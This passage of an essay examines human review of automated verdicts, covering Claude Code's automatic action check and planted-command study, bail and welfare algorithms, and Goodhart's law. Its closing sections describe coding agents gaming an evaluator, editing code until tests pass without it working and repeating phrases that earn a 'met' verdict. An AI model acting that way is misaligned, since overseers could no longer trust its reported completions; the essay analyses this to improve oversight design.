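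Advising begins to turn into deciding when the software recommends an action instead of only reporting a problem. An engineer who reads that three modules don't compile still has to work out what to do, which means thinking about what the modules are for. If the software tells her to close the goal, she can agree without thinking about the modules at all. The recommendation is still advisory, but she only has to accept or refuse a choice the software has already made. The 2014 analysis suggests that choosing an action themselves keeps people aware of the situation, so they cope better when the automation fails.

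A recommendation can affect decisions separately from the prediction it accompanies. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when they began to receive recommendations along with an algorithm's risk predictions, even though the predictions stayed the same.

The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers in Berlin ran both, with students as participants. Manzey and colleagues describe one in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. One aid diagnosed faults, a second also recommended what to do, and a third carried out the steps once the student had confirmed them. Students had difficulty returning to manual control only after using the third aid, so the damage in this experiment appeared when they stopped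 doing the work, not as soon as they received a recommendation. Automation bias appeared with all three aids, including the one that only diagnosed faults.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the 2014 findings may not apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and the predicted pattern is hard to see in those four. Airline pilots did better routine work with more automation, but military personnel in one experiment did worse. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of six measures.

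*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews worked in a nuclear power plant simulator. Their measured awareness of the situation rose as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction. Wickens and colleagues objected to the kind of failure used, the small number of crews, and the measure of awareness. The measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues also noted that the crews' own ratings of losing touch with the process did follow the predicted trend.

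Software engineers are professionals doing complex work, so they resemble the disputed cases more than they resemble the students. A team should watch for its reviewers losing skill, but it has no good estimate of how much they will lose.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest experiment on people who supervise coding agents. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. During each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands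 (89 per cent).

A second reviewer is useful mainly for catching what the first misses, and the testers caught very little that the check missed. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of them. Asking a person to review every command the check allowed would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17 per cent of the planted commands early on but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length. The testers' overall rate, 13.6 per cent, is just below the one in seven from the earlier example, at which asking a reviewer was never worthwhile.

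That figure may not apply directly to working engineers. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the study to support making the automatic check the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and they may have known less about which commands were normal. Testing with planted commands also doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless ones, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

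Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This agrees with the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

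Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of single permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they want something else, even if it contains no mistake, but that preference is information the software lacks. A plan describes a whole piece of work, whereas a permission request concerns one step. Closing a goal could resemble approving a plan, provided the software asks only occasionally and describes the result in terms the user cares about.

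Permission requests often leave out information the user needs to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Even an attentive user can't judge such a request without opening the script.

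In an independent experiment with clearer prompts, people refused much more often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant as it attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. The prompts described the actions in plain language, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond the request. Their job was easier than that of Anthropic's testers in some ways, because sessions lasted only about 11 minutes and more than a third of the actions deserved suspicion.

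A second group in Yan's experiment saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them. These were all seven unrequested actions and 3 of the 11 that the task required. If the model's verdict had been decisive, blocking all ten would have stopped every unrequested action but also the three required ones. Because the verdict was advisory, people completed 97 per cent of the required actions but let through 46 per cent of the unrequested ones.

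Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. The unrequested action approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 84 per cent of this group allowed. But 43 per cent let the assistant read private messages. Yan's standard counts both as errors because neither was part of the task. A user who was glad of the call would disagree, and no fixed rule could have predicted that.

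A third group wrote standing rules before the assistant started, and blocked the least. They could allow a type of action, forbid it or be asked each time, and they chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the software asked them about. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that infers its user's preferences from past approvals could therefore get them wrong.

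### Checking finished work

Judging whether a goal is met takes longer than approving a command, and the reviewer must also know what to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines 71 cases in which an agent's work contained a silent defect, one that raised no error. In one task, the code handled refunds wrongly, and rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not have exposed the problem. A participant had to think of a test specific to the task, obtain output that revealed the defect, understand what it meant and get the code corrected. Even participants who had the revealing output did not always succeed. Participants checked the work better in a second round, so this skill can improve.

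An agent's record can look complete even when its work isn't. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants used either a chat or a view of the agent's workflow to judge whether it had completed several tasks. The same case was hardest in both formats. The agent had read a set of existing reviews, as it should have, but did not use them to filter out old reviews before it updated a spreadsheet. Someone who only checked that the agent had read the reviews would have missed the error.

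Better displays may not make reviewers much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants who reviewed the usual long list of steps missed small errors that had important effects. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. Gains in speed or confidence are therefore not reliable evidence that such a display has improved accuracy.

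In the migration, then, an engineer who reruns the test suite mostly gets information she already has from the signal. She learns more by checking something the tests don't cover, such as by issuing a refund in the running application or counting the values the agent has labelled "any".

### When overrides work

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judges could overrule it. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

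Nobody can directly check whether these overrides were sound, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new crime if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate what similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have done. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't count as less accurate just for releasing more people.

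On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent did better. This strongly supports Meehl's suspicion of overrides, but it also shows that some people can make good ones.

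The best judges weren't more experienced than the others, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have been better at using relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also reacted to irrelevant events, releasing fewer people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

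Call workers at a child welfare hotline offer a more hopeful example. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm scored each case's risk from 1 to 20, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a software fault had miscalculated some of the inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

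The workers often made up for the fault. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases the software marked for mandatory investigation, but 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. Their concern about the underestimated cases was often justified, since more than half of those they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

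De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. The workers could still hear the call and consult the county's records, which contained the correct information even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. New workers who had always had a score might do less well. The study is retrospective, so it can't separate these causes. The workers' task was also easier than the judges' in one respect, because the workers were correcting a malfunctioning algorithm, while the judges had to improve on one that worked.

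### When review is worth having

Review is most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that isn't reflected in the signal and can check the work without relying on the agent's summary. For example, an engineer might know that a customer relies on an undocumented feature of the old application, and she can add information by trying that feature in the new version. If she reads only the evaluator's reason and the test results, she is trying to improve on the evaluator's judgment with the same evidence. Irrelevant information can also mislead reviewers, as it did the less accurate bail judges.

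The number of requests also matters. Anthropic's testers were noticeably worse after 50 prompts, so a team that sends every closure to one person may get little from most of her reviews. It would do better to send her the goals where her knowledge matters and use the compiler to check things like whether every module compiles. If a signal is new, wider review is reasonable until the team has measured how often the signal is right.

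Seniority and confidence are poor guides to who should review, so a team has to measure each reviewer's accuracy too. It can mix goals whose true state it knows, including some false completions, into a reviewer's ordinary work. With the losses in the earlier example, asking the reviewer could be worthwhile only if she caught more than 22 per cent of false completions. If she catches 9 out of 20, the team can be 95 per cent confident that her rate is above that level, but 8 is not quite enough. The team must also count how much finished work she rejects, because a reviewer who rejected every goal would catch all 20 false completions.

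## Do advisory scores stay advisory?

A reviewer who spots false completions is little use if she can't easily act on them. Suppose the engineer who reviews the TypeScript migration must write a report whenever she reopens a goal, and her manager tracks how often she disagrees with the evaluator. She may soon approve nearly everything, which would make the evaluator's verdict binding in practice. Governments, insurers and banks have used advisory scores for decades, and in several cases their staff seem to have responded similarly.

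### The sceptics

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term *quasi-automation* for systems in which people do little more than rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. At some borders, algorithms analyse passenger records and suggest whom the police should search. Officers may in theory ignore a suggestion, but an EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, and the police also use searches to learn whether the algorithm is choosing the right people. Wagner therefore thinks officers are very unlikely to ignore a lead. That judgement rests partly on conversations with people who know the system, not on a count of ignored leads, so it is better evidence of how quasi-automation could arise than of how common it is.

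Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation: operators have too little time, training, support or information, they must adapt to the system instead of the system serving them, they carry heavy liability if it fails, and they rarely disagree with it. Rare disagreement is the easiest sign to measure, but it may only mean that the system is accurate.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and makes a broader case against relying on human review. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who does almost nothing. Fourteen stress human discretion, but most of the research Green reviews finds that people use discretion badly. London police, for instance, judged a facial recognition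 system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms give a false sense of security and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the department disciplined the detective and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

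Green's evidence includes two opposite failures. The London police trusted the machine too much, whereas many American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants, often with bad results. Both failures are reasons to doubt human review, but only the first makes an advisory score binding, because a judge who overrides a score badly has still made the decision.

A score can influence a decision without determining it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a decision has no use. A good advisory score should change what people do fairly often, so a better test of whether it is still advisory is whether people depart from it when they have good reason.

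### When producing a score is itself a decision

European judges had to distinguish advising from deciding in a case about a German credit agency, SCHUFA. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman, OQ, whom a lender refused a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96 per cent according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to enter into contracts.

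Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them with safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, notes that a bank employee had made the final decision to refuse. Companies had generally understood that such a human step kept them outside Article 22.

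The court disagreed, and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If the bank's decision were the only one, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the scoring worked.

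The finding about refusals covers only low scores. Banks might refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still look carefully at everyone else, in which case the score would be decisive for refusals and advisory for approvals. An engineer could treat an evaluator the same way, accepting every "not yet met" without question but checking each "met" herself.

Lawyers have raised two main objections to the ruling. One, from Verfassungsblog, is that the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and mere information when another does. The other is that SCHUFA has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a customer will use the result. This is a serious practical problem for the agency, but it arises because a signal's authority depends on how it is used.

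In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing doubt the court's factual premise because, in their experience, credit agencies' contracts usually tell lenders not to rely on the score alone. But such a clause only labels the score as advisory, and it doesn't show how often banks lend to people with low scores. The stronger part of the objection is that the Court of Justice took the claim about "almost all cases" from the German court and did not measure it. The ruling therefore provides a test for other lenders but is weak evidence of how they behave.

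In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people can demand an explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach a result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The SCHUFA test continues to apply until the EU adopts new wording.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires designers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and override or stop them. High-risk systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but AIhub reports that the EU's Digital Omnibus has delayed meaningful enforcement until 2027–2028.

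Britain has relaxed its rules on automated decisions and clarified the test for human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they offer safeguards such as human intervention and a way to contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result.

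These rules protect people from decisions made about them, so they don't normally cover closing a software goal. The SCHUFA test is still useful to a team tracking goals because it depends on what happens after a bad score rather than on who signed the decision.

### Polish clerks and the unemployed

One of the few published counts of how often staff departed from an advisory score comes from Poland's job centres, which scored unemployed people from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, using questions with fixed answers, and the software gave each piece of information between 0 and 8 points. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2 per cent of people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III, where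 the help available was very limited.

The designers meant the tool to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. But a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that clerks had changed the profile in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Accuracy alone probably doesn't explain this, because a profile is partly a judgement about what help a person should get, and clerks working independently would hardly have agreed in more than 99 per cent of cases.

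The count may still understate the clerks' influence. Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, but others used it as part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. If a clerk did this by steering the interview, the software would produce the profile she wanted and nobody would record an override. An engineer could do the same to an evaluator by rewording a completion condition until the verdict is "met", and a team that counts only formal overrides would miss it.

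The system also made it difficult to change a profile. Niklas found that the software didn't fully match the law, including the rules for making such changes. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces such discrepancies to choices officials made during development. A right to override has little effect if the software has no convenient way to use it. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, reported in 2019 that clerks also lacked time, feared repercussions from their supervisors and assumed the process was objective.

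The government's reason for introducing the tool probably discouraged overrides too. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* says officials presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country. Clerks who often overrode it would have worked against that aim, even though the rules allowed overrides. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same clerks, argues that earlier research paid too much attention to the mental limits of people who rely on machines and too little to the conditions they work in.

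Poland's constitutional court ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because the government had not set out in law what data the tool could use. The government ended profiling the following year. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the published law set out little more than that there would be three profiles. The rule for assigning them existed only in the software, so people found it very hard to learn why they had received a particular profile, let alone to argue that a clerk should change it.

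### A target for staying close to the prediction

In Poland the pressure on staff was mostly indirect. Journalists and patients' lawyers have accused the American health insurer UnitedHealth of pressing staff much more openly to follow nH Predict, a tool that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool for members of Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older people.

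In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days an algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 per cent, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of documents obtained by the health news site STAT. *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' account of STAT's investigation, adds that employees faced pressure to follow the projections almost exactly or lose their jobs, while the company publicly called the algorithm merely a guide.

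For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 3 per cent is about twelve hours and 1 per cent about four. STAT began its series with a projection of that length, for an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. Another insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying for her care on the 17th day, according to the story's opening, which is reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The 1 per cent figure was an overall target, so one patient might have been able to stay longer if others left early. But a case manager who wanted more time for a patient would still have had to worry about the average.

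UnitedHealth Group describes a very different process in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says that care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but may not deny it. If a coordinator can't determine that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and do not rely on nH Predict. About 1,500 coordinators work on whether patients should stay longer, and they use nH Predict to help plan discharges and schedule case reviews.

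Both accounts could be partly true. A physician may sign every denial while the prediction affects when a coordinator refers a case. If the coordinator also has a target based on the prediction, she has a reason to refer patients who stay longer than predicted. The physician would then make a real decision, but only about cases that the tool had helped to select. A team that lets an evaluator choose which goals an engineer reviews has the same problem, because the engineer never sees the goals that the evaluator leaves out.

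The effect on patients is harder to establish. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using the company and its tool together, this doesn't show which of them caused the rise. The patients' lawyers also say that over 90 per cent of appealed denials based on the tool's estimates are reversed. If so, many denials were wrong, but few patients appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases.

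The lawsuit's *Complaint* (2023) alleged that UnitedHealth used the 1 per cent target to limit employees' discretion. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care.

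In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents, dating back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. Those documents could show whether the targets affected individual staff. The court did not require the tool's source code, and it did not decide whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, shows that the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. Expert reports and motions on whether the case can proceed as a class action were still to come.

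### Opinions with the force of law

A score can also gain authority because other people's rules refer to it. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and have long described their grades as opinions. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, also used ratings to set how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds.

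A rating-agency analyst could now change a bond's legal status by changing its grade. A broker who thought a downgrade was mistaken could object, but might still need more capital the next day. The agency had only given an opinion and the regulator had only written a general rule, so neither had decided what should happen to that broker.

The danger of relying on ratings became clear in the financial crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it gave its top rating in 2006. In the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, Congress ordered federal agencies to replace references to ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Since 2013 national banks have had to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments, though they may still consult a rating. The SEC removed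 ratings from its main rule for money market funds in 2015.

Congress made ratings advisory again in these rules, but the change took several years and left private contracts that refer to ratings in force. This was possible partly because the references were in published rules, where officials could find and delete them. A team may find it harder to make a score advisory again if several other programs read its goal record and nobody has kept a list of those programs.

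### Judges who went back to their habits

People can also drift away from a score, as judges in Kentucky did. A law passed in 2011 required them to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, and favoured release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Even these changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

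This is consistent with the finding that Kentucky judges changed their bail decisions when they began to receive recommendations, but it suggests that how closely people follow a score in its first months is a poor guide to how closely they will follow it later. An engineer may follow a new evaluator closely in January and largely ignore it by June, or the reverse, so a team needs to keep counting overrides well beyond a short trial.

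The judges' independence may not have been good for defendants or the public. The law's supporters had hoped for many more releases, but missed court appearances and pretrial crime rose along with the small increase in releases, so some of the judges' caution may have been reasonable. Kentucky therefore shows only that a score can stay advisory even when a law favours following it.

### Approval moves to an automatic check

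In coding agents, people have handed over authority much more openly. Early in 2026, Claude Code users had to approve every file change and shell command by default. In March Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a model checks each action, lets it run if it looks safe and blocks it if it looks risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this first version as a research preview, which users had to turn on. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless a user had chosen another setting. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

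Many users had stopped approving each command well before August. By June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed nearly as much, such as any Python program. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

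When a user writes a standing rule, she changes an advisory arrangement into one that decides. Unlike a Polish clerk who stopped disagreeing with the computer, she leaves a written record of the change. But she probably wrote the rule with a particular command in mind, and it may allow much more than she intended.

Making auto mode the default therefore took away less human control than it might seem. The mode ignores the broadest standing rules because they would let commands skip the automatic check, so users with such rules gained a check they hadn't had. It did replace human judgement with a model's for users who had been reading every request, but anyone can switch back.

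Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence for the change than users' very low rejection rate for single permission requests. Anthropic thinks the low rate suggests that many users were approving requests by reflex, but most commands are probably harmless, as the company acknowledges.

When someone sets a goal in Claude Code, the evaluator can close it without her. Auto mode also removes most of her remaining chances to look at the work, because she may not see individual commands unless the agent asks her directly or the automatic check blocks too many actions. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

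### Why people follow a score or abandon it

Much of this behaviour makes sense if reviewers respond to how following or refusing a score will affect them personally. Suppose a reviewer thinks a recommendation has probability q of being wrong. She loses F if she follows a wrong recommendation and D if she departs from a right one. Departing also takes effort k, whether or not she is right. Her expected loss is qF if she follows and (1 − q)D + k if she departs, so she will depart only when q is greater than (D + k)/(F + D).

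The table uses illustrative numbers to show how the threshold moves.

| Situation | F | D | k | Chance of error at which she departs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no extra effort | 10 | 10 | 0 | Above 50% |
| Departing requires a written reason | 10 | 10 | 4 | Above 70% |
| Following a wrong score is easy to excuse | 2 | 10 | 0 | Above 83% |
| Easy to excuse, and a written reason required | 2 | 10 | 4 | Never |
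| Following a wrong score brings most of the blame | 10 | 1 | 1 | Above 18% |

In the fourth row, the reviewer follows the recommendation even when she is certain it is wrong, because following it loses her 2 and departing from it loses her 4. She would do this without trusting the machine, so training her to recognise automation bias would not help. In the release example from the off-switch game, the team wanted her to block the code whenever it had more than a one-third chance of being broken. Her own threshold differs only because of how the organisation treats her.

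F and D also depend on whether anyone discovers the mistake. If an engineer reopens a finished goal, her manager may notice the delay that afternoon, but if she approves an unfinished one, the fault may not appear for months, and she can then point to the evaluator's verdict. The Detroit detective's case shows that following a machine can also bring severe blame, but the punishment came after an unusually public failure. A small chance of such blame may influence daily work less than a supervisor who checks the figures every week.

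The last row may help explain Kentucky. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone may face public anger if that person commits a crime. If she detains someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody can prove her mistake. So it takes little for her to override a recommendation to release. Stevenson's results don't establish that fear of blame was the reason, and it can't explain every court. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode recommendations to detain much more often than recommendations to release, which is the opposite of what fear of blame would predict.

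Workload can make a signal binding even if the reviewer has nothing to fear from disagreeing. Suppose an engineer must review 300 closed goals in a day, and a proper review takes ten minutes. In a seven-hour day she can review 42 properly, and she must approve, refuse or postpone the other 258 without a real look. If other people are waiting for the goals to close, she will probably approve them.

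A target for agreement limits how many verdicts reviewers can override. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 verdicts and 50 are wrong. If reviewers must agree with at least 99 per cent, they can override only 10, so at least 40 wrong verdicts will stand even if the reviewers identify all 50. A minimum number of overrides, which might seem to follow from Wagner's test of regular disagreement, can force reviewers to overturn correct verdicts. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong and reviewers must override 50, they will overturn at least 40 correct ones.

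A signal also gains authority when other systems treat it as fact. The evaluator may be right about nine in ten of the goals it marks complete, but the goal record contains only the word "complete", so the next program treats the goal as finished. If a later goal depends on three others, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of really being finished, the chance that all three are is about 73 per cent. An engineer who doubts one of them may have to stop several agents that have already started on the later work, so overriding the signal becomes more disruptive the longer she waits.

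A manager who sees reviewers approve nearly all of an evaluator's verdicts may take this as a reason to let the evaluator close goals by itself. But reviewers who feared blame, lacked time or had a target to meet would also have approved nearly all of them.

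## Does a metric get worse once it decides?

An evaluator whose verdicts were right 95 per cent of the time while engineers made the decisions may be right less often once it closes goals by itself. Social scientists have warned since the 1970s that people change what they do once something depends on a measure, and agents may do the same. Managers who let an evaluator close goals usually rely on its record and expect it to stay about as accurate.

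### Goodhart and Campbell

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about central banks that had found stable statistical relationships, such as between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, and had tried to steer the economy with them. He observed that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased this in the better-known form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

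A metric can become less reliable once it decides, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team reviews its past code migrations and finds that the new code nearly always worked when all the tests passed. In those migrations, somebody was trying to write working code and ran the tests afterwards. Once passing the tests ends the run, an agent keeps changing the code until they pass, and the team begins to see migrations that pass the tests but don't work. The past migrations include hardly any of these, so the team can't use them to predict how common such failures will be.

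The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes. He argued, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was school achievement tests. He thought they could be good indicators under normal teaching but lost their value when teachers aimed at the scores.

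### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, each of which can affect a goal record. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

- *Regressional.* The proxy and the goal are correlated, but imperfectly, so whoever picks the highest score partly picks luck. A team that runs the migration five times and keeps the version with the best score will tend to keep one that is less good than its score suggests.
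- *Extremal.* The relationship holds over the usual range and breaks down outside it. Cutting a checkout page's response time from 180 to 120 milliseconds probably helps customers. An agent that pushes it down to 5 may have done so by showing them yesterday's prices.
- *Causal.* The proxy and the goal go together only because something else produces both. Agents that work carefully may also write long completion notes, but an evaluator that insists on long notes will get longer notes and the same work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes this point about the length of a model's answers, which may go with quality only because informative answers tend to be long.
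- *Adversarial.* The agent works on the proxy itself. For example, it might repeat whatever statements have led the evaluator to return "met", whether or not they are true.

Regressional failure is the easiest to deal with, because a team that knows the correlation can correct for it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the relationship can look reliable until it breaks down. Adversarial failure depends on the agent's ability. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak for it, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

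### Picking the best score

The regressional case is simple to calculate. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attempt that scores s then has an average true quality of 0.8s. If an agent makes 100 attempts and the software keeps the one with the best score, that attempt's score averages about 2.5, but its true quality averages only about 2.0.

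| Attempts | Average score of the best-scoring attempt | Its average quality | Its average quality if one attempt in 100 has a scoring fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

If the scoring has no faults, selecting the attempt with the highest score is still well worth doing. As the number of attempts grows, the top score overstates quality by more, but the chosen attempt also keeps getting better. The overstatement causes trouble when a rule compares the score with a fixed standard. Suppose the team needs a quality of 2.0 and lets the software close the goal when an attempt scores 2.0. An attempt that just reaches that threshold has about a one-in-four chance of being good enough. The team would have to raise the threshold to 2.5 for an even chance, and to about 3.5 for a nine-in-ten chance.

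The last column assumes that one attempt in 100 gets an enormous score regardless of its quality, perhaps because its tests never ran and the pipeline counted that as success. Ten attempts seldom include one with a faulty score. With 100, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one, and if there is one, the software chooses it. With 1,000, the software almost always chooses an attempt with a faulty score, which is on average no better than one picked at random.

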